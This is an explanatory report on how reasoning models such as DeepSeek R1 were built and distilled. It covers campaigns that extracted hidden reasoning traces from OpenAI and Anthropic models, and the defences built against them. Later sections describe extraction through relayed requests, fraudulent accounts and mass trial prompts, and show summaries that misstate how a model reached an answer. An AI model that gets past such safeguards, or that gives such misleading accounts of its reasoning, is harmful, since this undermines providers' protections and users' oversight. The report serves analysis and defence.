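R1-Zero was nearly as good as R1 on the AIME and better on graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). The four stages mainly improved programming and made the model a usable product. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, reached a similar conclusion after trying R1-Zero. It found little or no incoherence in the model's reasoning on those puzzles, and judged that human-written examples are unnecessary where answers are easy to check but help a model reason about other things.

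R1 roughly matched OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1, which scored 79.2% on the AIME and had a programming rating of 2,061. R1 did somewhat worse on the science questions. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, it solved 75% of the problems, compared with 80% for o1.

DeepSeek put the cost of the final training runs at $294,000, assuming $2 per hour for each chip. About $202,000 of this went on R1-Zero. The total excludes failed experiments and the base model, which cost roughly another $6 million. Even so, the reasoning stage was cheap for a company that already had a strong base model and knew what to do.

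### How long the others took

| Reasoning model | Company | Release date | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Late November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
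| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks |

The earliest of these were not as good as o1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that QwQ, for example, solved 50% of the AIME problems. That was a little above o1-preview's 45% but well below the full o1. Outsiders first matched the full o1 and published how they did it in January. By then OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3.

Ten weeks would have been very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing, but DeepSeek already had its own reinforcement learning algorithm and experience with language models for mathematics. By the end of the year, it also had a strong new base model. The release of o1 gave it a reason to combine them at scale.

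Moonshot published its method for Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek published its own, so neither could have learned from the other's paper. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without tree search, process reward models or a separate model to predict rewards. Moonshot reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME. The two companies settled on very similar methods within the same few months, which suggests that the simple approach was not very hard to find once people knew the goal was reachable.

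The day after R1's release, Lambert argued that "new technical recipes normally aren't moats", because a proof of concept or a leak usually gets the knowledge out. In o1's case, the proof of concept may have been enough.

### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's outputs?

Nine days after R1's release, OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI's terms of use forbid distilling its models to build competing products. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, went further and told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, though Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. Neither statement made clear whether the suspicion concerned R1 or its base model, or whether DeepSeek had supposedly copied reasoning or only ordinary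 answers.

DeepSeek's researchers answered the charge during Nature's peer review, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text by other companies' models. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that some of those pages held "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not included them on purpose. These statements do not rule out that someone at DeepSeek trained a model on answers requested from ChatGPT.

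The dates support DeepSeek's account of how its model learned to reason. Its base model's training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so any OpenAI text in that data would have come from older models that did not reason at length. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, so to collect them later, DeepSeek would have needed a way to extract them, as OpenAI and others accused Chinese companies of doing in 2026.

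DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own conversational version. That gain can't have come from o1's traces in the base model's data, because the base model was released before o1. DeepSeek's description leaves it unclear whether the experiment itself also took place before o1's launch, which would be strong evidence of independent discovery. The test's stated purpose was to make sure that the base model had never seen such traces, which required only that the base model predate o1.

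Two outside experts found DeepSeek's account believable. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for Nature, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs. The replications do not establish whether DeepSeek used those outputs.

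If DeepSeek did train on ordinary answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI claimed, it would have saved money on data and perhaps got a better base model. But it would not have learned how OpenAI rewarded o1, because a model's answers don't contain the algorithm that trained it. DeepSeek would still have had to discover that simple rewards at large scale were enough. If DeepSeek's account is right, it found its recipe without OpenAI's data, though it still benefited from knowing that o1 existed. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether DeepSeek got some of its training material unfairly, and much less about whether it worked out the method.

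Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's most senior research executives, wrote on X in the week after DeepSeek released R1 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas OpenAI had used on the way to o1. His post is the best public evidence that the two methods are similar, since OpenAI has never published its own.

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its training, largely because of its place in the market, but it did not publish everything. The day after the release, Lambert listed what was missing: which problems DeepSeek had trained on, how it had scaled the rewards, how it had balanced the different kinds of data in the last stage, and how its training software worked. He called the data "absolutely crucial".

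The expanded paper filled many of these gaps eight months later. It gives the learning rates and the number of attempts per problem, describes the training software, and breaks down the practice tasks: 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by going through peer review, according to a comment in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. But it did not release the full set of tasks. In one version of the paper, Guo and colleagues promise to release the data at an address given only as "xxx", and in the final version they offer only samples. The software that DeepSeek released runs the model but does not train it.

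Other groups found out how much the missing details mattered. In March 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tsinghua University published an open recipe called DAPO, with training code and 17,000 mathematics problems. When they first applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, they reached only 30% on the AIME. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model.

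DAPO closed the gap and finished at 50% through several changes that sound minor. One was to drop any problem on which the attempts were all correct or all incorrect, since such problems teach the model nothing. Another was to raise the clip's upper limit, so that unlikely but successful attempts could gain probability faster. DeepSeek had apparently found something similar. In its expanded paper, it reports a clip value of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, compared with a typical value of 0.2, and says that too low a value hurts performance.

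## What a model gains by training on another model's reasoning

A company can use distillation to make a reasoning model without rebuilding the training recipe. It trains an ordinary language model to imitate the text of an existing reasoning model. For smaller models, this can work better than the original method, reinforcement learning. In ByteDance's experiment, reinforcement learning brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to about 50% on the 2024 AIME. The same model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on R1's output.

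### How distillation works

The developer first chooses problems. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) distilled o1 using olympiad-level mathematics problems. They dropped any that relied on a picture, asked for a proof or had no known answer. The remaining problems had numerical answers, which are easy to check.

The teacher then answers each problem, and the developer saves the visible output, which for most closed teachers excludes the reasoning trace. This output is cheap. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) put the price of 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at $173.

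Developers then filter the traces. The simplest filter removes every trace with a wrong final answer, but a trace can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the same open model's reasoning. The strongest teams checked whether their training traces worked and repaired those that didn't. NVIDIA warns that a convincing trace can still teach a model the wrong shortcut.

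The developer then fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on a small, selected set of examples. The student reads the problem and the beginning of the teacher's text and predicts the next token. Training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely. For a problem $x$ and a teacher's text of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

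where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to each token. In the divisor example, the trace reaches the false step "3 × 147 = 31" and continues with "Hmm". A student that would have accepted the 31 and moved on might give "Hmm" a probability of 5%, which adds about 3.0 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. Over many such examples, the student learns when to doubt its own work.

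This is also why distillation takes so much less computation than reinforcement learning. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, a model receives a single 1 or 0 for a 5,000-token attempt. In distillation, a trace of the same length gives the student 5,000 corrections, even on a problem it could not have solved. The developers of the most capable models have no better model to copy. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

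Finally, the developer tests the student on problems that were not in the training set and compares the result with its score before training, because fine-tuning can make a model worse.

### The early experiments

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, finished their experiment about ten weeks after o1's release. They took a model built for mathematics, with 72 billion weights, and trained it first on ordinary solutions that another model had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, then on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini, a smaller model specialised in such problems.

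A lead of one problem means very little, but matching o1-preview so soon with plain fine-tuning was still impressive. It is less clear what the student learned from. OpenAI hid o1's traces, so the team had to prompt the model carefully to write out long solutions, and that text may have differed from its hidden reasoning. The team also chose not to disclose the distillation fully.

In a second test, the team fine-tuned a general-purpose model on 10,750 of these mathematical samples in English and Chinese. The model improved on open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics, from 77.2 to 87.2 on one benchmark. Its factual recall did not improve (10.6% before, 10.4% after), and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92.0 to 86.5. The model seems to have learned a way of working from the samples, but not many facts.

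The *s1* study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, from early 2025, used only 1,000 traces. The team chose problems for quality, difficulty and variety, and took the reasoning from a Google Gemini model that showed its full thinking at the time. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights did better than o1-preview on the AIME. Training on all 59,000 examples in the team's pool instead made little difference. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. The traces probably taught it to keep working and check itself.

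DeepSeek went to the other extreme and trained its students on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares several of them with R1 itself:

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
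| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so the largest student here needs far less memory than R1 but nearly as much computation per token.

The small students' scores depend heavily on the test. The smallest solves 84% of MATH, a set of competition problems that are mostly easier than the AIME's, but does only a little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions.

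### Answers, summaries and traces compared

These studies don't show how much of the gain came from the traces and how much from the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this using R1 as the teacher, because its real traces are available. They trained two small students, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model from Meta with 8 billion, on 10,000 problems. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and JEEBench contains mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from India's engineering entrance exam.

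| What the student learned from | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Answers and traces reconstructed from them | 66.4% | 29.7% | 44.8% | 16.3% |
| Answers and traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
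| Answers and real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone helped Llama slightly and made Qwen considerably worse. Qwen already seemed to be optimised for MATH500, so more training could easily do harm. A student model that learns to imitate short answers may also stop writing out the steps it relied on. Adding summaries raised every score by one to three points, but Qwen still scored lower than it had before training.

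Training on real summaries from a closed model worked much worse. Qwen scored 27.6% on JEEBench when Zhang and colleagues trained it on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, but 1.6% when they added OpenAI's summaries of that model's reasoning. The sample summary in their paper suggests a reason. It describes a plan to compute one quantity and then another, and to make each step clear, but contains none of the arithmetic. A model trained on such summaries may learn to describe the steps of a solution without carrying them out.

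Even real traces do not always help. Llama's score on a programming test fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after training on them, while Qwen's rose from 28.9% to 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues think the training text was too mathematical in style for programming.

### Rebuilding the missing reasoning

The reconstructed traces in the table came from a method called trace inversion. The copier starts with an open reasoning model, whose traces anyone can read, and uses a second model to summarise those traces. The copier then trains a third model to reconstruct each full trace from the problem, the answer and the summary. The trained model can then do the same with a closed model's answers and summaries, and the student trains on the reconstructed traces.

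The figures above were obtained with the 1.5-billion-weight distilled model as the helper, which is much weaker than R1. When the inversion model had summaries to work from, its traces were on average 81% as long as R1's real ones and shared roughly half their tokens. These traces are not accurate copies, but they don't have to be, because a student can learn from any sensible reasoning that leads to the right answer, even if the teacher never used it.

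Training on reconstructed GPT-5.4 mini traces raised Llama's score on MATH500 from 42.1% to 52.4%, while training on the model's answers and summaries lowered it to 16.4%. Training Llama directly on traces from R1, the helper in this case, would have given 59.6% without using OpenAI's model.

That comparison is a little unfair to the method, since R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these tasks. Inversion should be most useful when the closed model is far better than any open one. With the weak helper, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on reconstructed traces, compared with 19.7% after training on the helper's own. With R1 as the helper, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 questions to 80.8% with 15,000, and a company could afford to ask millions.

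### OpenAI's experiment

In November 2026, OpenAI published its own test with a much stronger teacher, an Astra-class model, and more realistic work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on what a user normally sees: the final responses, the reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with its tools. Both copies then had a light round of reinforcement learning.

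The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). They are for the most compute OpenAI tested for answering, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test.

| Test | Stage | Student that saw summaries | Student that saw exact traces |
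|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The exact traces gave a clear advantage here, but not everywhere. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after reinforcement learning, the student trained on the exact traces led only at the highest compute level. With less compute, the student trained only on summaries did better. At about 16,000 tokens, for example, it scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on the exact traces.

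The most likely explanation is that long traces teach a student to think at length, which hurts it when it has to stop early. Entrants in NVIDIA's contest had the same problem with long traces that contained the right logic but ran out of room before the answer. A rival might therefore gain little from hidden reasoning if it wants a cheap, quick model, but it would gain more if it wants the best possible performance on hard tasks.

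The light reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained with summaries from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, a much bigger gain than the exact traces had provided. Summaries were far less harmful than in the GPT-5.4 mini experiment. Tool interactions may explain some of this, because a record of the commands a model ran and their output shows much of the work, unlike a short answer to a physics problem.

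OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a copy acquires. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion and tested only one student model with one training procedure, though it plans to vary both. Its figures support the claim for expensive, difficult work. But the student trained on summaries still reached 73% of the score of the student trained on full reasoning on one test, and 80% on the other, although part of both students' scores must come from the original model's abilities and its own reinforcement learning.

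### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can make a company's use of compute several times more efficient. It describes the evidence as patchy, and the gain varies greatly between tests. To match the distilled R1 models on the science questions, an ordinary model would need several times more compute in its initial training. To match them on MATH, it would need several orders of magnitude more.

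A fairer estimate covers many skills. Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the reasons, so it accounts for at most a sixfold gain in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models are another rough guide. They are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

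Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, according to Epoch AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get and how much compute it has to train on them.

The savings have limits. Small student models lose ability, as the R1 family shows, and an Epoch AI writer would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of skills. Distilled models may also look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

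The student model also needs its own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error at large scale before it can reason well across many kinds of task. The company copying a rival's model still has to build practice tasks and the software to run them, and pay for the training. Distillation gives the student a better starting point, but Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

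### What perfect hiding would protect

The R1 experiment gives a rough idea of how much a rival would lose if a company hid its traces so well that nobody ever extracted one. Training on real traces raised Llama's MATH500 score by 17.5 points. Training on traces reconstructed from answers and summaries raised it by 8.1 points, and training on traces reconstructed from answers alone raised it by 2.7. For Qwen on JEEBench, the gains were 15.4, 8.0 and 1.4 points. In these two cases, hiding the traces removed about half of the gain, and withholding the summaries as well removed most of the rest.

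Those proportions are uncertain. Llama scored as well on JEEBench with reconstructed traces as with real ones when summaries were available. The students were small, the helper was weak and the training sets were tiny by a large company's standards. With R1 as the helper, Llama did better on MATH500 with traces reconstructed from answers alone than with the real ones (62.0% against 59.6%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because inversion leaves out the dead ends in R1's thinking. No real copier has the teacher as a helper, but hiding traces probably gives less protection as open models catch up with closed ones.

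Even if a closed model's reasoning traces are perfectly hidden, a rival can also use the visible output without imitating any reasoning. It could use the closed model's answers as the answer key for problems that have none, then train its own model, the student, on those problems by reinforcement learning. It could also ask the closed model to judge which of the student's attempts is better and why. OpenAI lists such judgments among the things a student can learn from.

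Instead of hiding its model's reasoning traces, a company could show traces that are hard to learn from. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting a teacher model's traces cut student models' accuracy by up to 61.3% without making the teacher's answers worse, and that the effect was larger for stronger students. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a copier can ignore the rewritten trace and reconstruct one from the answer.

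The company can't spoil the answers in the same way, because customers are paying for them. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off, since the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost considerably or make the copies much worse. Even if a company hid its model's reasoning perfectly, a rival would still have good reason to copy the model, though the copy would be weaker and need more reinforcement learning.

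## Whether companies can keep the written reasoning hidden

Companies have so far failed to hide their models' reasoning completely. In summer 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al.) showed that people with ordinary paid access could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The companies blocked the method after the researchers reported it.

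The team had no original traces to compare its recovered text with, but on 120 programming problems, the text's length was usually close to the number of reasoning tokens the company had reported. The team estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would cost about $720, plus the price of the original answers. The *s1* study had needed only 1,000 traces to turn an ordinary model into a fairly good reasoning model.

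The cryptographer Matthew Green reported the underlying weakness to the companies in May. By his account, they did not accept that it had any security implications. The weakness was still there when Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say happened

By then, others were already trying to collect hidden reasoning in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that started in the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted the operation's pattern. It then found related activity by more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July, according to The Tribune. OpenAI could not tell whether all the users worked for the same organisation, but it attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with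 Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi.

OpenAI said the 16,000 requests were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the company did not disclose how many worked, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI also gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot, and it declined "for security reasons" when CyberScoop asked for more, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). The security concern may well be real, since explaining how OpenAI identified the users would help the next group avoid detection, but without that evidence outsiders cannot check the attribution.

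Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that in one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were talking to Kimi. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. The 300,000 figure counts relayed requests, so Moonshot could have obtained far fewer reasoning traces this way.

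Anthropic accuses four other Chinese companies of running large campaigns of their own:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected written-out reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered some Kimi customers with Claude and kept part of the exchanges for training |
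| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Relayed selected customers' requests to Claude and collected reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning traces and used Claude to clean them up for its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Put its own users' conversations through Claude to make training data |

These totals also include exchanges that yielded no reasoning. Most of Zhipu's, for example, went on cleaning up text that it had already collected.

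Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", but its September report explains little about how. Anthropic gave slightly more detail in February 2026, when it first accused Moonshot. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Such evidence could be convincing if outsiders could check it.

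In July, before the September reports, Moonshot denied that it had made its newest model, Kimi K3, by distillation. The denial does not cover the relayed requests. China's commerce ministry has said that charges of industrial-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The ministry has also threatened to retaliate if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies.

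### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude's reasoning?

Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, and people suspected distillation almost immediately. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, while developing K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he cited information held by the US government. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers objected that nobody had shown any evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to say whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

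The companies' later reports support part of the accusation. Anthropic describes a Moonshot campaign that was under way from May, before K3 came out, and an earlier one it had disclosed in February. But it says nearly all of the 300,000 relayed requests went to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The two busiest days OpenAI reports came more than a week after K3's launch, so anything collected then came too late to be used in the model Moonshot had presented.

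K3 also sometimes introduces itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt's statistical analysis found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This is fairly weak evidence about reasoning traces, because a model could pick up the name from Claude's ordinary answers, including those posted on the web. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for the OpenAI text in its base model's training data.

Panfilov and colleagues could test the question better because they had some of Claude's actual reasoning. They gave K3 a problem and the first few words of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on it. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. If K3 had trained on a lot of Claude's reasoning, those few words might be enough to make it continue in Claude's style. The Indian Express reports that the team asked each model 90 questions.

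In one test, the team measured how many short phrases K3's answers to 30 hard exam questions, half of them in science and mathematics, shared with the opening of Claude's answer to the same question. The opening was only 1% of Claude's reasoning. For comparison, the team repeated the test on Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, and also had K3 and Inkling continue from each other's openings.

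| Model | Source of the opening words | Science and mathematics, without and with the opening | Other subjects, without and with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | 0.411 → 0.414 | 0.306 → 0.320 |

K3's answers moved towards Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions. None of the changes in the other three rows was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. So K3 does not seem to copy the style of just any model whose words it receives. However, its unaided answers in science and mathematics already shared twice as many phrases with Inkling's as with Claude's, so they had less room to move towards Inkling's.

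Two further tests supported the same conclusion. K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 predicted the exact wording of Claude's and GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. A short opening from Claude also made the reasoning of K3 and GLM-5.2 more like Claude's, but had no comparable effect on Inkling or DeepSeek-V3.1.

The team says its analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". The questions were few and came mostly from benchmarks. The recovered traces may differ from the real ones, and the team could not collect more because the companies had closed the route. It also did not control how the open models were run. Even if K3 did learn from Claude's reasoning, the tests can't show how Moonshot got that reasoning. Moonshot could have extracted the traces itself, bought them, or trained on text that somebody else had generated with Claude.

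The results fit Anthropic's accusations reasonably well, since both models that moved towards Claude came from companies that Anthropic accuses based on its own account records. DeepSeek is an apparent exception. V3.1 came out in 2025, before Opus 4.8 existed, and the July 2026 campaign was probably too late to affect V4-Flash. But in February Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek of an earlier campaign, which could have affected V4-Flash. That campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges, compared with over 3.4 million for Moonshot. According to Just Security, DeepSeek effectively used Claude to score answers during reinforcement learning, which may have passed on little of Claude's style. K3 probably trained on some text derived from Claude's reasoning, but how much that contributed to its abilities is unknown and can't be determined from a similar style.

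### How well the new defences work

OpenAI has published figures for its new protections. It used automated attackers, which adapted their methods as they went, to try to recover hidden reasoning from two of its models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives the average success rates:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
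|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI trains the model to resist such requests, checks its inputs and outputs, restricts how developers can reuse hidden reasoning, and investigates coordinated accounts. OpenAI designed and ran the test, which compares two different models as well as two sets of safeguards. Still, a fall from more than half to one in 500 is too large to be explained by a small difference between the models.

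How much a rival could still collect depends on how many requests it can send. As an illustration, if the rates applied to each request separately, the 16,000 requests in late July would have yielded about 8,600 traces at 54% but only 32 at 0.2%. But Alibaba's campaign against Claude reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, which at 0.2% would yield up to 6,000 traces a day until someone noticed. Catching the accounts is therefore nearly as important as blocking individual requests.

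Even when the average success rate is low, one method can work nearly every time. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each with a different approach. The great majority failed, and the company based a larger campaign on the ones that succeeded.

Anthropic's September report gives no success rates to compare with OpenAI's. It says that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, so that a stolen transcript is less useful for training, and that Anthropic may ask suspicious customers to prove who they are. The best sign that these defences matter is the report's account of Zhipu's attempt to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because the safeguards were spoiling the results, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

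Banning accounts does not stop a campaign for long. When Anthropic banned the accounts used in the campaigns it disclosed in February, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Alibaba had a second set of accounts ready when it lost the first. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

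A company can also buy conversations instead of asking the questions itself. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought logs from data vendors, who got them from apps and services that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up a service that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so it could keep the conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says this is much harder to prevent, because the people asking the questions are often legitimate users. If hidden reasoning stays hidden, such logs contain only answers, summaries and records of the model's tool use, though a student model can still learn a fair amount from those.

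These protections may have a limit, because a model has to be able to read its own earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that such reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden" unless the model reliably refuses to reveal it. Mythos seems to be the only model family that nobody has attacked, and the public could not use it. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

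### What hiding costs users and researchers

People who pay for reasoning have practical reasons to want to read it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues from the point of view of a developer who runs AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He writes that the chain of thought isn't completely reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Reading it may let the developer stop the agent before it does something destructive, like deleting files, instead of discovering the problem afterward.

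Companies offer summaries instead, but these can mislead. Panfilov and colleagues compared one of Claude's summaries with the reasoning they had recovered for a geometry problem from the 2025 AIME. In the summary, the model appears to work through the triangles step by step. In the recovered text, it recognises a known exam problem and states the correct answer before trying to solve it. The summary would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the model had solved the problem or remembered it. The team found many unfaithful summaries but didn't measure how common they are. Some of the GPT models' reasoning was also nearly illegible, which a tidy summary would hide.

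Hidden reasoning can also expose the user's own secrets. The team examined 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted publicly with the encrypted reasoning still attached, and found at least one sensitive item in the reasoning of 328 of them. Sessions from real users contained 62 access keys for online services and 33 passwords. Some developers had cleaned up the visible text before posting, but they could not read the encrypted reasoning to remove secrets from it. Asking a model to clean up a session often made the leak worse, because the model would list the secrets in its hidden reasoning while working out what to delete.

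In response, Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman told Wired that the company valued independent research and had begun building short-term protections. He denied that the researchers had recovered personal data from Anthropic's systems. His denial is consistent with the paper, whose private data came from files that users had published.

The companies answer demands for openness mainly by citing safety. OpenAI says a model that learns from another's output can acquire its dangerous skills without its safeguards. The student model could then help with a cyberattack that its teacher would have refused to assist. Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation helped a model gain dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, though its September report gave no figures for this. OpenAI's experiment with exact traces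 and summaries offers some support, at least for student models with plenty of compute.

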